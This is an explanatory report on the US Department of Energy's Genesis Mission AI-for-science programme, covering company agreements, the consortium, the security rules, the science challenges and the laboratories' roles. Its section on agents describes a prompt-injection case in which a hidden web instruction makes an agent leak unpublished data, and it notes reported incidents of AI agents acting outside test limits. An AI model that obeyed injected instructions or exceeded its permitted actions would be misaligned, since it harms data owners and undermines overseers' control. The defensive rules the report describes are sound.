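In December 2025 Gil gave Congress reasonable measures of progress: computing capacity, the size and readiness of the datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt the models. Computing capacity is the easiest of these to buy and announce. In November 2026 he told Wilkinson that making existing datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort".

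## Company agreements, the consortium and the rules on access and security

On 18 December 2025, eight days after the first awards, DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including companies whose chips, cloud services and AI models the platform would need. Many of the organisations sent people to meetings at the White House or in Congress that day. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties hope to do together, but it does not normally oblige either of them to spend money or deliver anything.

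The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) gives the full list. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI offer AI models. AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel and Nvidia design chips. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Armada, CoreWeave, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM and Oracle sell computers or rent out computing power. Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus and Radical AI are young companies that apply AI to laboratory science and engineering. The others are Accenture, DrivenData, Palantir and XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs prize contests. Each of the 24 either had answered a DOE request for information or already had a project with the department or its laboratories.

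### What the memorandums commit each side to

DOE's announcement gave no amounts, deadlines or deliverables. Its one firm condition was that products made for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not depend on one manufacturer's hardware.

OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum with DOE as a framework for sharing information and coordinating work. Any project would need a follow-on agreement with its own scope and rules. Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership" on energy, biology and scientific productivity, but said only that it "seeks to provide" its Claude models and a team of engineers, who would build agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Neither company promised DOE a specific amount of any product or service, and neither reported that DOE had promised to buy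 anything.

The 24 memoranda are not identical. Joseph Krause, chief executive of Radical AI, said his company "went back and forth" to fit its memorandum to its speciality, a closed-loop laboratory run by AI and robots, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*.

Most of the concrete work is done under separate arrangements, some of which predate Genesis. OpenAI had already installed reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories can use them. Anthropic had introduced Claude at Livermore and worked with the NNSA on a classifier for nuclear risks. AWS was developing AI tools with the Idaho laboratory to cut costs and development time.

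By July 2026 DOE had made commercial models available through a single gateway. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that DOE promised scientists "No waiting on procurement" in its demonstration video. The terms of use must therefore have been settled in advance, but the prices and conditions don't appear to be public. The big hardware deals with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle came before the memorandums, and it is hard to attribute any particular contract to the memorandums.

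### The consortium

DOE opened the Genesis Mission Consortium on 9 February 2026 to give outsiders a single point of contact. DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists the consortium's tasks as finding partners for members, publicising funding calls, handling agreements and tracking how projects turn out. TechWerx administers the consortium as a partnership intermediary, an outside body that a federal agency uses to deal with companies and universities. RTI International, a nonprofit research institute in North Carolina, operates TechWerx.

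Members can join working groups on four subjects: building and testing AI models, combining data under common standards, running supercomputers and cloud services, and automating work with robots. RTI describes the groups as a way to form teams for "future project agreements", so members do not receive a project or money just by joining one.

At the launch, RTI said the consortium would make it easier for companies of any size, universities, philanthropic funders and other nonprofits to take part. But Gil did not announce that universities could join until July. The Department of Energy (2026) listed the members at that point as all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations.

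DOE had consulted universities early on, bringing more than 400 university and philanthropy leaders together near Washington on 18 February. DOE's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) records that university representatives still didn't know what they were expected to do for the mission or what they would get from it. Participants also complained that negotiations over inventions and data could stall a collaboration before it began, and they asked for standard agreements. DOE staff wrote the summary from anonymous notes with the help of AI tools, so it is good evidence of which complaints came up but not of how many people shared them.

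Members contribute computing power, AI tokens, expertise or other support, and in return gain access to shared computing, data and facilities, according to the grant consultancy Everglade. Contributing can also give a company the chance to show its products to the 17 laboratories, which are large potential customers. The publisher Wiley, for example, plans to offer its research tools to scientists across the laboratories and to give DOE leaders and industry partners an early look at possible uses, according to Research Information's *Wiley joins US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission Consortium*.

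### How much of the $800 million is cash

On 22 July 2026 DOE announced that members had committed more than $800 million. This was over three times the $250 million from DOE's own budget that Gil announced for research awards the same day. DOE said the commitments included computing resources and credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. It did not say how much of the total was direct funding, the only item that is clearly cash.

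The best example with a stated dollar value is Google's gift of $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, which AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reported. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models. The gift is entirely in kind and makes up at most 5% of the total.

A dollar in credits is worth less than a dollar in cash, because the laboratory can spend it only with the company that gave it. The value of the gift also depends on how it is measured. For example, credits with a list price of $10 million could cost the company $4 million to honour and save the laboratory only $3 million, if that is how much it would otherwise have bought. DOE has not explained how it valued the commitments, or over how many years members will deliver them.

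By October the total had roughly tripled. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. The title suggests that most of these contributions are also in kind.

Credits meet a real need. Gil told Brookhaven's staff in February that there was a "massive" gap between the computing DOE had and what laboratories and universities could use, Zhang reported. But credits can't pay the curators who prepare data or the technicians who keep robots running.

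### What the order requires and what DOE has published

Section 5(c) of the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) sets no deadline for any of the rules on outside partners.

The order calls for "the highest standards" of vetting for everyone who seeks access. DOE has published a procedure in the American Science Cloud's *Getting Started*. A project leader who has won a Genesis award fills in a questionnaire about the resources the team needs. After approval, each team member applies for an account, and if reviewers accept the application, the leader adds that person to the project. DOE does not explain there what the reviewers check or why they might reject someone.

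According to the same guide, the single login accepts the usual credentials of staff at Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge and SLAC. Staff at Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia and Pacific Northwest use a department-wide DOE login, which may work only from the laboratory's own network. People from other institutions have to create a new account.

Congress may add its own restrictions. In July the House passed a defence bill with an amendment that would bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public areas of every DOE laboratory, though the Senate could still change it. The amendment concerns physical entry to the sites, but the platform is meant to let people work remotely.

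The order calls for "uniform and stringent" processes for data access. DOE's main public response is *AI Security and Safety*, a guide for Genesis teams. Teams may not enter restricted data into an AI service unless the data's owner and the responsible institution have approved that exact service and workflow. They must also find out how long the supplier keeps the data and whether it may use the data to train models. These rules are fairly stringent but not uniform. DOE says they don't replace each institution's own requirements, so a university and a laboratory on the same team may still have to follow different rules.

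Export controls limit who may receive sensitive technology, and sharing it with a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export. The order requires outside collaborators to comply with these controls. DOE's guide applies the same approval rule to export-controlled information as to other restricted data, and warns that outputs may need the same protection. For instance, an AI model's summary of a controlled report may also be controlled.

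The guide also applies the approval rule to classified information. DOE's general policy on generative AI covers applications built for Genesis but excludes AI that is part of a national security system. The NNSA runs its own teams on the platform and may well have unpublished rules for classified systems.

The largest gap in the rules is ownership of inventions. The order calls for clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for discoveries from AI-directed experiments. DOE's security guide has no such policy, and no other Genesis-wide rule on inventions has been found. The terms of individual awards may settle who owns inventions. DOE also links Genesis teams to a separate governance registry.

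The terbium search described earlier shows why rights are hard to assign. A university chemist asks the question, a company's model proposes the protein, one laboratory's data are used to train the surrogate and a robot at another laboratory makes the sample. American patent law recognises only people as inventors, so someone has to show that a person contributed enough to the idea, and the partners then have to divide the rights. At the February summit, participants asked for a default rule on the ownership and licensing of publicly funded data, especially where companies take part.

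### Limits on AI agents

DOE's most detailed rules concern agents. One rule covers agents that can read private data, read outside material, and send information out. For example, an agent that can read unpublished alloy measurements and send email might leak the measurements if it opens a web page where a stranger has hidden an instruction to do so. DOE tells teams to remove one of the three abilities, or to put an enforced control or a person between them.

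DOE also warns that telling a model never to delete files is not access control. The operating system or another program has to block the deletion. A person must approve certain actions beforehand, including overwriting data, submitting expensive computing jobs and changing equipment settings. Teams must cap an agent's running time, costs and number of jobs, and must be able to stop it without relying on the agent itself. Emergency stops for physical equipment belong in hardware or control software that the AI cannot alter.

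In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had acted outside test limits, though no known source connects those incidents with Genesis.

These precautions are sensible and specific enough for an engineer to test. However, DOE calls the guide a "practical starting point" and doesn't say who checks whether the teams follow it.

### Security of the connected machines

Ian Lee (2026), a director at the security contractor ShorePoint, argued in *The Genesis Mission has a security problem* that the laboratories built their supercomputers as isolated systems for a small group of vetted users. Genesis connects them to commercial clouds, outside partners and autonomous agents. A stolen login could then give access to several systems at once, and a tampered software package could run on sensitive federal machines. Lee also doubted that the laboratories had the monitoring tools or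 analysts to notice unusual behaviour among so many users.

Lee's employer sells security services, so he has an interest in pointing out security risks, and he did not say that a breach had occurred. But the risks he described follow from the design, because a shared login works in many places, which makes it both useful and risky.

DOE has set out some security measures. The mission's infrastructure team is responsible for the security of models, data and systems, according to slides published by Argonne National Laboratory (2026). Under the guide for teams, they should fix the version of any outside software, review it before each update and give each agent its own identity, which staff can revoke separately. Lee proposed measures for the system as a whole: security assessments designed for supercomputers, better monitoring, and including security staff in the design from the start. DOE's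 public documents don't show how much of this it has done.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

The companies that supply the mission also advise it. The American Science Cloud's *AmSC November Webinar Slides* list AWS, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Dell, HPE, Cisco and Nokia as industry collaborators, and the project has an industry council. All the new machines with a named chip supplier will use AMD or Nvidia processors. Free credits could deepen the dependence on suppliers, because a team that builds two years of work around one company's model will have to pay or rebuild when the credits run out.

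DOE replies that it has many suppliers and asks for products that run on any hardware. The gateway offers models from competing companies, and DOE is developing open-weight models that laboratories could run themselves. These measures protect DOE reasonably well against supplier price increases. They help less when a scientist's agent works well with one model and badly with its replacement, because teams have to repeat their tests whenever the model changes.

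Suppliers may also own the tools used to test their models. DOE's guide recommends Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI systems, but notes that OpenAI bought it in 2026. The guide therefore advises teams evaluating OpenAI's models to consider adding an independent tool.

### Public data and private gain

Taxpayers paid for the datasets and instruments that make the laboratories attractive to AI companies. The order requires partnerships to "maximize public benefit", but it also promises companies protection for their trade secrets.

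Companies can gain a good deal without taking any data, because expert feedback from the laboratories' scientists is valuable and would be hard to buy. Before Genesis, OpenAI and the laboratories held an event where more than 1,000 scientists at nine sites tested AI models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback for future systems. Anthropic said it would use what it learned from working with DOE to develop its tools.

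The exchange may still be fair, since the scientists get better tools and the companies pay much of the cost. The public would need to see the terms of the agreements to judge this, especially whether a company may train its commercial models on laboratory data. DOE's guide leaves it to each team to check whether the service it uses allows such training.

Companies may not benefit equally. A December 2025 legal commentary on Mondaq predicted that organisations with mature systems for data governance, cybersecurity and export controls would get priority. That would favour large firms over start-ups, although the list of 24 included several small companies.

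### Access for ordinary scientists

In the autumn of 2026, the American Science Cloud was open only to teams that had a Phase I Genesis award (the smaller, exploratory kind) and separate approval for the Model Access Gateway, according to the cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In late October, the gateway offered chat, a basic tool for building agents and programmatic access to models. DOE had also advertised agentic workflows, data discovery and model evaluation, but the cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* page listed these as "planned but not yet active".

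Sokhansanj and Arnold expected a narrow start, with federal researchers and a small group of partners. The actual start was somewhat broader, because the award teams also include universities and companies. A small first group makes sense for an untested system because it limits the damage from mistakes and eases Lee's problem of monitoring many users.

Participants at the February summit said that DOE's application process for supercomputer time suited mature projects, but that an exploratory AI project's methods might be out of date by the time it was given access. They proposed three tiers: quick credits with little paperwork, a fast upgrade for projects with promising results, and full allocations for proven work. DOE has not announced such a system for the platform, or a date when scientists without awards can apply.

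Gil has a much larger ambition, which he described in November 2026 as an "Internet of Science", according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Everglade's account compares the idea with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which grew from four nodes in 1969 to 111 in 1977. The comparison is a reasonable argument for starting small.

### Biology and nuclear work

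AI and automated laboratories could speed up the search for medicines but also make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens. Sokhansanj and Arnold pointed out that Genesis began while the federal rules for such research were incomplete. An executive order of May 2025 had required the White House science office to revise the screening of synthetic DNA orders, replace a withdrawn policy on risky pathogen research and plan for work done without federal funding. Several of these tasks were unfinished in December 2025.

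Federal rules clearly apply to government-funded research, but they may not cover a private scientist who uses a federal model or dataset for experiments in a private laboratory. DOE's plan to release open-weight models makes this situation more likely. Girishankar and Borges of CSIS raised the related concern that a model trained on sensitive federal data could reveal dangerous knowledge to its users. They found no framework in the order for weighing security against openness.

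Some of the companies' work with the laboratories addresses these hazards directly. OpenAI and Los Alamos developed tests of how scientists can safely use AI systems at the laboratory bench, where a model may interpret images as well as text. Anthropic developed a classifier with the NNSA. Both projects could help detect risks, but neither establishes who may use a powerful biological model or for what purpose.

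In nuclear energy, the companies have begun with paperwork. Microsoft and the Idaho laboratory are exploring how AI can organise and draft documents from existing technical material. The AI does not perform safety analyses, and human experts remain responsible for checking the drafts and making the decisions. This arrangement depends on those experts reading the drafts carefully. DOE's guide says people may approve a steady stream of requests without reading them, and tells teams to give the AI fewer permissions if that happens.

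## The 26 science and technology challenges of February 2026

DOE published its list of 26 challenges on 12 February 2026. The order's 23 January deadline applied only to sending the list to the president's science adviser, and DOE didn't say in the announcement when he received it.

The Department of Energy says it selected each challenge for its potential to bring measurable benefits to Americans and to make use of the mission's AI systems, facilities and partnerships. The announcement includes no scores or rejected candidates, so outsiders can't tell how the department applied those criteria. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that most of the challenges grew out of existing laboratory projects. The nuclear energy challenge, for example, builds on digital twins at Idaho National Laboratory. Using existing projects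 was a sensible way to fill a list in 60 days, because the laboratories already had staff and data for these problems, but they may not be the problems the country most needs to solve.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes each challenge in about a page under four headings: the problem, the AI solution, why DOE is suited to the work, and the expected national benefit. No heading covers costs, milestones or how to judge success.

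### The list and its targets

DOE said the challenges span its energy, discovery science and national security work but did not sort them by area. The table groups them by main purpose, although a few, such as microelectronics, could fit in more than one group. All eight security challenges belong to the NNSA.

| Group | Challenge | Numerical target |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Reenvisioning Advanced Manufacturing and Industrial Productivity | None |
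| | Reimagining Construction and Operation of Buildings | None |
| | Securing America's Critical Minerals Supply | None |
| | Delivering Nuclear Energy That is Faster, Safer, Cheaper | Schedules at least twice as fast; operating costs down by more than 50% |
| | Accelerating Delivery of Fusion Energy | None |
| | Transforming Nuclear Cleanup and Restoration | None, but mentions 2040 |
| | Securing U.S. Leadership in Data Centers | None |
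| | Predicting U.S. Water for Energy | None |
| | Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy | Decisions 20 to 100 times faster; cost and reliability at least 10% better |
| | Unleashing Subsurface Strategic Energy Assets | None |
| Discovery science | Scaling the Biotechnology Revolution | Rough: production faster "by orders of magnitude" |
| | Discovering Quantum Algorithms with AI | None |
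| | Realizing Quantum Systems for Discovery | None |
| | Recentering Microelectronics in America | None |
| | Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories | None |
| | Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality | Rough: time to market from years or decades to between months and a few years |
| | Enhancing Particle Accelerators for Discovery | None |
| | Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos | Rough: analysis faster "by orders of magnitude" |
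| National security | Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence | Rough: developing plutonium purification methods in days, not months |
| | Accelerating Nuclear Threat Assessment, Preparedness, and Response | Rough: from detection to response in hours, not days |
| | Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research | Manual cataloguing cut about tenfold |
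| | Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities | None |
| | Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence | None |
| | Safeguarding Nuclear Materials from Proliferation Threats | None |
| | Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise | Planning and documentation time cut by over 50% |
| | Strengthening Deterrence Through Attribution of Nuclear and Radiological Signatures | None |

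Four of the 26 challenges have a reasonably definite numerical target: nuclear energy, the grid, historic nuclear data and streamlining nuclear production. Five more have a rough one, and 17 have none. No challenge has both a measurable target and a date. The cleanup challenge comes closest because it mentions 2040, the year in the cleanup office's long-term vision, but DOE promises only a "significant" reduction in a liability it estimates at $540 billion.

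Even the four definite targets lack a baseline. DOE doesn't specify which reactor schedule AI should halve, for example, whereas the Exascale Computing Project recorded its starting points. Some gaps are understandable, since nobody can sensibly promise a date for finding dark matter. The gaps in the fusion challenge are harder to excuse because DOE already has a fusion roadmap. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) lists the roadmap's six areas of work, from structural materials to the engineering of a whole plant. The challenge refers to the roadmap's milestones but does not repeat any of them.

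DOE opened only part of the list to outside proposals. Its *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026) explains that the March call for applications covers 17 of the challenges and four needs of the platform. The call leaves out the eight NNSA challenges and the one on buildings. It describes the 17, including the three discussed next, in much more detail than the February list does.

### The power grid

Data centres, factories and electrification are pushing up demand for electricity. Before a utility connects a large new power station or data centre, engineers have to check that no line will overload if another one fails. They use software to calculate the flow of power along every line, and repeat the calculation for many combinations of demand, weather and broken equipment. DOE wants AI to speed up these studies and to help grid operators in real time.

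DOE's March call proposes two planning tools. The first is a foundation model of the whole power system, which would learn from network maps, operating records, market data, environmental conditions and past events. The second is a "copilot", an agent that sets up cases in the engineers' existing software, runs them and interprets the results. The copilot looks less risky, because software that engineers already trust would still do the physics calculations.

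Utilities hold the critical data, and DOE describes them as risk-averse. It therefore requires teams working on grid planning or operations to include an American electricity company or similar body that can supply real data. The teams must also devote at least a fifth of their effort to demonstrations. DOE also wants researchers to study whether the random noise that some privacy methods add to hide each utility's records makes a model's advice less reliable.

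The speed target is easy to test. To meet it, a study that now takes ten working days would have to take half a day at 20 times the speed, or about 50 minutes at 100 times. But a new connection also needs permits, equipment and construction, so the customer's wait would shrink by much less.

The 10% target is more troublesome. Fuel prices, the weather and regulators all affect electricity bills, so it would be hard to show that AI caused a fall. If AI could influence only a quarter of what customers pay, it would have to cut that quarter by 40% to reduce the whole bill by 10%. "Reliability" could mean fewer power cuts or shorter ones. It is also unclear whether 10% is a minimum or a maximum, because DOE wrote "at least" in the list and "up to" in the press release of the same day.

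### Nuclear energy

Nuclear plants have a history of long delays and rising costs. DOE wants to use AI to design, license, manufacture, build and operate them, with people supervising. Its March call divides the work into eight areas, which also cover uranium supply and the design of an underground repository for used fuel.

To license a reactor, a developer has to document that the design is safe, and a change to one component can affect many parts of the application. An AI system connected to the engineering models could rerun the affected calculations after each change and redraft the relevant pages for an engineer to check. Nuclear News reported in April 2026 that DOE had completed a demonstration of AI drafting, in which a tool from the company Everstar generated one chapter of a licence application.

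For operations, DOE proposes digital twins that compare a plant's sensor readings with a model's predictions, detect anomalies and recommend action before something fails. For this work, the call focuses on small modular reactors and microreactors. DOE also wants autonomous laboratories and AI models to speed up the approval of new fuels and structural materials, which researchers must test under radiation.

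These tools need different data. Drafting depends on regulations and past applications, which are mostly text. A digital twin needs operating records, so each team must have an American partner from the nuclear sector that can provide them. The materials models need irradiation results, which are scarce, so DOE asks for methods that work with small samples. More information is in old DOE documents that companies can't see until someone has checked them for sensitive content, and one of the eight areas covers using AI for that check.

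Success would mean doing the work at least twice as fast and cutting operating costs by more than half. If a reactor took two years to design, three to license and five to build, using AI to eliminate the first two stages entirely would only just meet the speed target. AI would therefore have to speed up construction as well, which depends heavily on concrete, welding and deliveries. Halving operating costs would probably require running plants with far fewer people, which regulators would have to accept.

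### From quarks to the cosmos

Physicists test the laws of nature in hundreds of separate experiments, which last from a fraction of a second to decades and cost from about $100,000 to over $1 billion. Each tests only part of the theory, and physicists have no good way to combine all the results.

DOE proposes AI models that learn from combined data on particle collisions, nuclear decays and surveys of the sky. It hopes such a model could "internalize" the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. The model would then identify results that don't fit the theory and suggest extensions that agree with all the data. DOE acknowledges that this will require breakthroughs in AI.

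The March call also has more modest goals. One is to help the DUNE collaboration, which studies particles called neutrinos, publish its measurements sooner. Another concerns lattice QCD, a method that computes the force inside atomic nuclei on a grid of points. As physicists make the grid finer, each new sample differs less from the last, so the computer needs far more of them. An AI method that proposed more varied samples could save a lot of supercomputer time.

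The raw data are plentiful, but they come in many formats from many detectors. To use them together, researchers have to connect each detector's signals to the quantities in the theory and track the uncertainties.

Faster publication and calculations that use less computing are easy to measure, but a claim that AI has found new physics would need much more care. If a model examines a billion collisions and wrongly flags one in a million, physicists will have to investigate 1,000 false alarms. One good test would be to remove a known particle from the training data and check whether the model flags it in new data.

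### Gil's test for a suitable problem

Visiting Brookhaven on 6 February, six days before the list came out, Gil said that a problem well suited to AI probably has "good data scaling laws", as Zhang reported. Researchers often write a scaling law as this formula:

*error = floor + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ*

*N* is the size of the model, counted in adjustable numbers, and *D* is the amount of training data. Researchers find *A*, *B* and the exponents *a* and *b* by experiment. The floor is the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became.

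The exponent *b* determines how much extra data helps. If *b* is 0.1, ten times the data cuts the last term by about 21%, since 10⁻⁰·¹ is about 0.79, and halving the term would take 1,024 times the data. If *b* is 0.3, ten times the data roughly halves it.

The total error falls by a smaller percentage than the part caused by limited data. For example, a model might have an error of 0.30, made up of a floor of 0.10, 0.05 from its limited size and 0.15 from its limited data. If *b* is 0.1, ten times the data reduces the 0.15 to about 0.12 and the total to 0.27, an improvement of only 10%.

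To estimate *b*, a team can train models on 1%, 10% and 100% of its data and measure how the error changes. This costs much less than building the full system, so it is a good way to choose among early projects. Gil said the first, nine-month awards were meant to let small teams demonstrate such scaling laws, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications*.

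A good curve doesn't guarantee a useful result, however. The error usually measures how well the model predicts data similar to its training data, while a discovery may depend on a rare case that looks different. The difficulty of obtaining data also matters as much as the exponent. A thousandfold increase may be practical if the data come from a fast simulation, but not if each data point takes a year in a test reactor.

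#### Which challenges seem to pass

The evidence is strongest for particle physics, because of the Brookhaven model described earlier. For the other challenges, DOE's descriptions allow only an informed guess. Particle accelerators look promising, since DOE has extensive operating records from many machines. So do the parts of materials science where researchers can calculate a property with little computing or have a robot measure it thousands of times.

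Materials science also has problems that would probably fail. The March call describes fuel-cell catalysts that perform differently even when chemists make them in apparently identical ways. If the records don't capture what varied, that variation raises the floor in the formula, and more of the same records won't lower it. The chemists would first have to control or measure the missing variable.

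Several challenges lack data for more basic reasons:

- Underground reservoirs are mostly out of sight, so researchers have to infer their structure from indirect signals.
- Measuring a quantum system can destroy the state that the researcher wanted to study.
- Much of the historic nuclear archive is still on paper or in photographs.
- Seasonal water forecasts have only one winter a year to learn from, although simulations can supply artificial ones.
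- Nuclear forensics relies partly on records of past explosions, and DOE can't easily add to those.

For the grid, the data exist but belong to many companies. In biotechnology, DOE asks for AI that can learn from "sparse, noisy data" and for methods that reduce the amount needed, in effect admitting that the field may not yet have adequate data. IFP likewise warned that some fields lack the data or instruments for AI-led discovery and will still need ordinary research support.

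Gil's test hardly applies to the challenges that mainly involve paperwork. A language model may already draft safety documents well enough, but it is less clear whether anyone can verify what it wrote. Gil offered the test as a guide, so it would be unfair to drop a challenge over a doubtful result. A doubtful result is a good reason to collect data before buying more computing power for the challenge.

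### From 26 challenges to 33

IFP argued in the summer of 2026 that 26 challenges were too many, since the Manhattan Project had one goal. It wanted DOE to pick a handful with measurable outcomes, though it recognised that laboratories and members of Congress would resist cuts affecting them. DOE's funding supports IFP's case, as its call offered about $294 million for 21 topics, or some $14 million each. In contrast, IFP pointed out, one research campus with a budget of about $100 million a year was turning entirely to AI research on the brain of a single kind of fish.

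Gil announced at the summit on 22 July that the list would grow to 33 challenges, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). An increase was always likely because the order had called for a longer list. Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, told FedScoop that the expansion had been in development for "a number of months".

The new document, *Genesis Mission: National Science & Technology Challenges*, adds ten challenges. Four are about health: chronic disease, drug discovery, childhood cancer and veterans' care. The others cover predicting living systems, NASA's archive of space data, biological threats, weapon design, software security and operations in space. DOE also widened the buildings challenge to include roads, bridges and ports, and combined the two NNSA challenges on experimental capacity and on weapons design and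 production.

Historic nuclear data and the streamlining of nuclear production no longer appear as separate challenges. They had two of the four definite targets in the February list, and neither number appears elsewhere in the new list. The targets for the grid and nuclear energy are unchanged. Much of the older text is also the same, including the physics challenge's reference to experiments lasting "fractions of a section", which DOE had corrected to "second" in its March call.

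The drug discovery challenge is the first with both a number and a deadline. It aims, within ten years, to halve the time needed to bring a new therapy to patients, and so double the number of drug treatments that reach them. Halving development time wouldn't by itself double the number of treatments, though. If 50 successful drugs enter development every year, 50 come out every year, whether the process takes ten years or five. Speeding it up brings a temporary surge, but a lasting increase needs more good candidates or fewer failures. The challenge also proposes looking for new uses of existing drugs, which could provide some of those candidates.

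The health challenges differ greatly in how ready their data are. DOE and the Department of Veterans Affairs have worked together since 2016, and Oak Ridge already holds copies of the veterans' clinical and genetic data in a secure system with access to Frontier. Gil's test would be much harder to meet for childhood cancer. Doctors diagnose about 15,000 American children a year, but the cases are spread over hundreds of diseases. If there were 300, each would average 50 new patients a year. The agencies propose to train models across many hospitals without pooling the records. This would make more of the existing cases available, but researchers would still have to hope that what a model learns from one cancer helps with another.

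Other agencies now have defined roles. The White House assigned the Department of Health and Human Services to supply health data and clinical expertise, while DOE provides the supercomputers. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) will work with the NNSA on designing conventional and nuclear weapon parts. The Department of Homeland Security joined in July to work on software security, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

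The number of challenges is still a little uncertain. The White House's announcement includes one on natural resources, led by the Department of the Interior, that isn't among the 33. Science Societies reported that the Department of Agriculture also plans its own challenge. The Department of Energy plans to update the research topics for a second competition in fiscal 2027.

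## What the laboratories took on

Zhang reported that Gil, visiting Brookhaven in February 2026, said all 17 national laboratories were involved in the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Models Team Fact Sheet* and *Infrastructure Team Fact Sheet* also describe teams with experts from all 17. But involvement can mean running a shared programme or lending one expert to a committee, so Gil's statement is of little use without details of what each laboratory does.

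### A role for each laboratory

Some laboratories announced specific work early on. Savannah River said it would support four research teams (Department of Energy, *SRNL Contributes Key Expertise to DOE’s New Genesis Mission*, 2025). PNNL's *ModCon Projects* lists six for Pacific Northwest. Ames joined a team on critical minerals (Ames National Laboratory, *AI-Powered National Lab collaboration launches to secure U.S. critical minerals supply*). Berkeley (Berkeley Lab, *AI for Smarter, More Powerful, More Efficient Particle Accelerators*, 2026) and Princeton (Nuclear News, *PPPL-led STELLAR-AI to advance fusion research*, 2026) lead projects. For several others, the best evidence is a March 2026 list from the DOE Office of Science of the computers and data stores that laboratories were connecting to the American Science Cloud (AmSC).

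Sandia Lab News' *DOE launches Genesis Mission to transform American science and innovation* described the laboratory's AI work, from monitoring the grid to checking stockpiled weapons, in more general terms.

In the table, a laboratory "leads" if it heads an effort that includes other laboratories.

| Laboratory | Main Genesis role by early 2026 | Leads or supports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Expertise in rare earths for the critical minerals team | Supports | Ames National Laboratory |
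| Argonne | Runs ModCon, the AI models consortium | Leads | Argonne National Laboratory |
| Brookhaven | Prototype of the full platform, using its accelerator data | Supports; leads its own prototype | Zhang |
| Fermilab | Fermi Data Platform, for physics data | Supports | DOE Office of Science |
| Idaho | DeepLynx, a store of engineering data | Supports | DOE Office of Science |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Runs the accelerator team | Leads | Berkeley Lab |
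| Lawrence Livermore | Provides the mission's technical director | Leads | GovCIO Media |
| Los Alamos | **General statement of support only** | Unclear | Department of Energy |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory | Energy Data Exchange | Supports | DOE Office of Science |
| National Laboratory of the Rockies | Virtual test system for energy networks | Supports | DOE Office of Science |
| Oak Ridge | Runs AmSC | Leads | Argonne National Laboratory |
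| Pacific Northwest | Work in six model teams | Supports | PNNL |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | Runs STELLAR-AI, a fusion computing project | Leads | Nuclear News |
| Sandia | **General statement of support only** | Unclear | Sandia Lab News |
| Savannah River | Work in four model teams | Supports | Department of Energy |
| SLAC | Shared data facility | Supports | DOE Office of Science |
| Thomas Jefferson | High Performance Data Facility, with Berkeley | Supports | DOE Office of Science |

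The evidence supports Gil's statement, although there is little early evidence for Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the weapons laboratories. Each of the 14 laboratories outside the NNSA had a specific job by the end of March 2026. Los Alamos and Sandia were probably doing more than they had announced. By late April, Earl Lawrence of Los Alamos was leading the NNSA's work on AI models for Genesis (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). Sandia was developing a test vehicle that flew in May.

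The jobs differ greatly in size. Oak Ridge runs a $40 million programme, while the National Energy Technology Laboratory's listed role is to connect one data exchange. DOE also uses the word "lead" loosely. In the particle accelerator challenge, it calls Berkeley, Jefferson Lab and SLAC each a "leading lab", for three separate pieces of work.

### Who decides

Laboratory staff lead five mission-wide teams that the Department of Energy (DOE) set up for data, infrastructure, models, the national challenges and partnerships. *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (DOE, 2026) describes the challenges team as "federated". Its members stay in their own laboratories and DOE offices but work to common standards and milestones.

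Many of the ideas came from the laboratories, and DOE chose among them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026) traces the 26 challenges to 134 proposals from late 2024, a year before the executive order. Reviewers cut these to 33 and then merged overlapping ones to reach 26. The exact numbers need some caution because the slide that gives them appears to cite a folder on someone's laptop as its source. The history fits IFP's finding that most of the challenges grew out of existing projects.

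DOE also selects ModCon's model teams, after staff at Argonne and its partner laboratories organise workshops, propose criteria and analyse proposals. Each team has a short charter that sets its scope, milestones, datasets and tests, and how its model will connect to AmSC. The teams hold short meetings every two weeks, demonstrations every month and reviews every quarter. A team leader at Berkeley does not employ the Argonne scientists on the team, so these meetings are one of the few ways to keep everyone on schedule.

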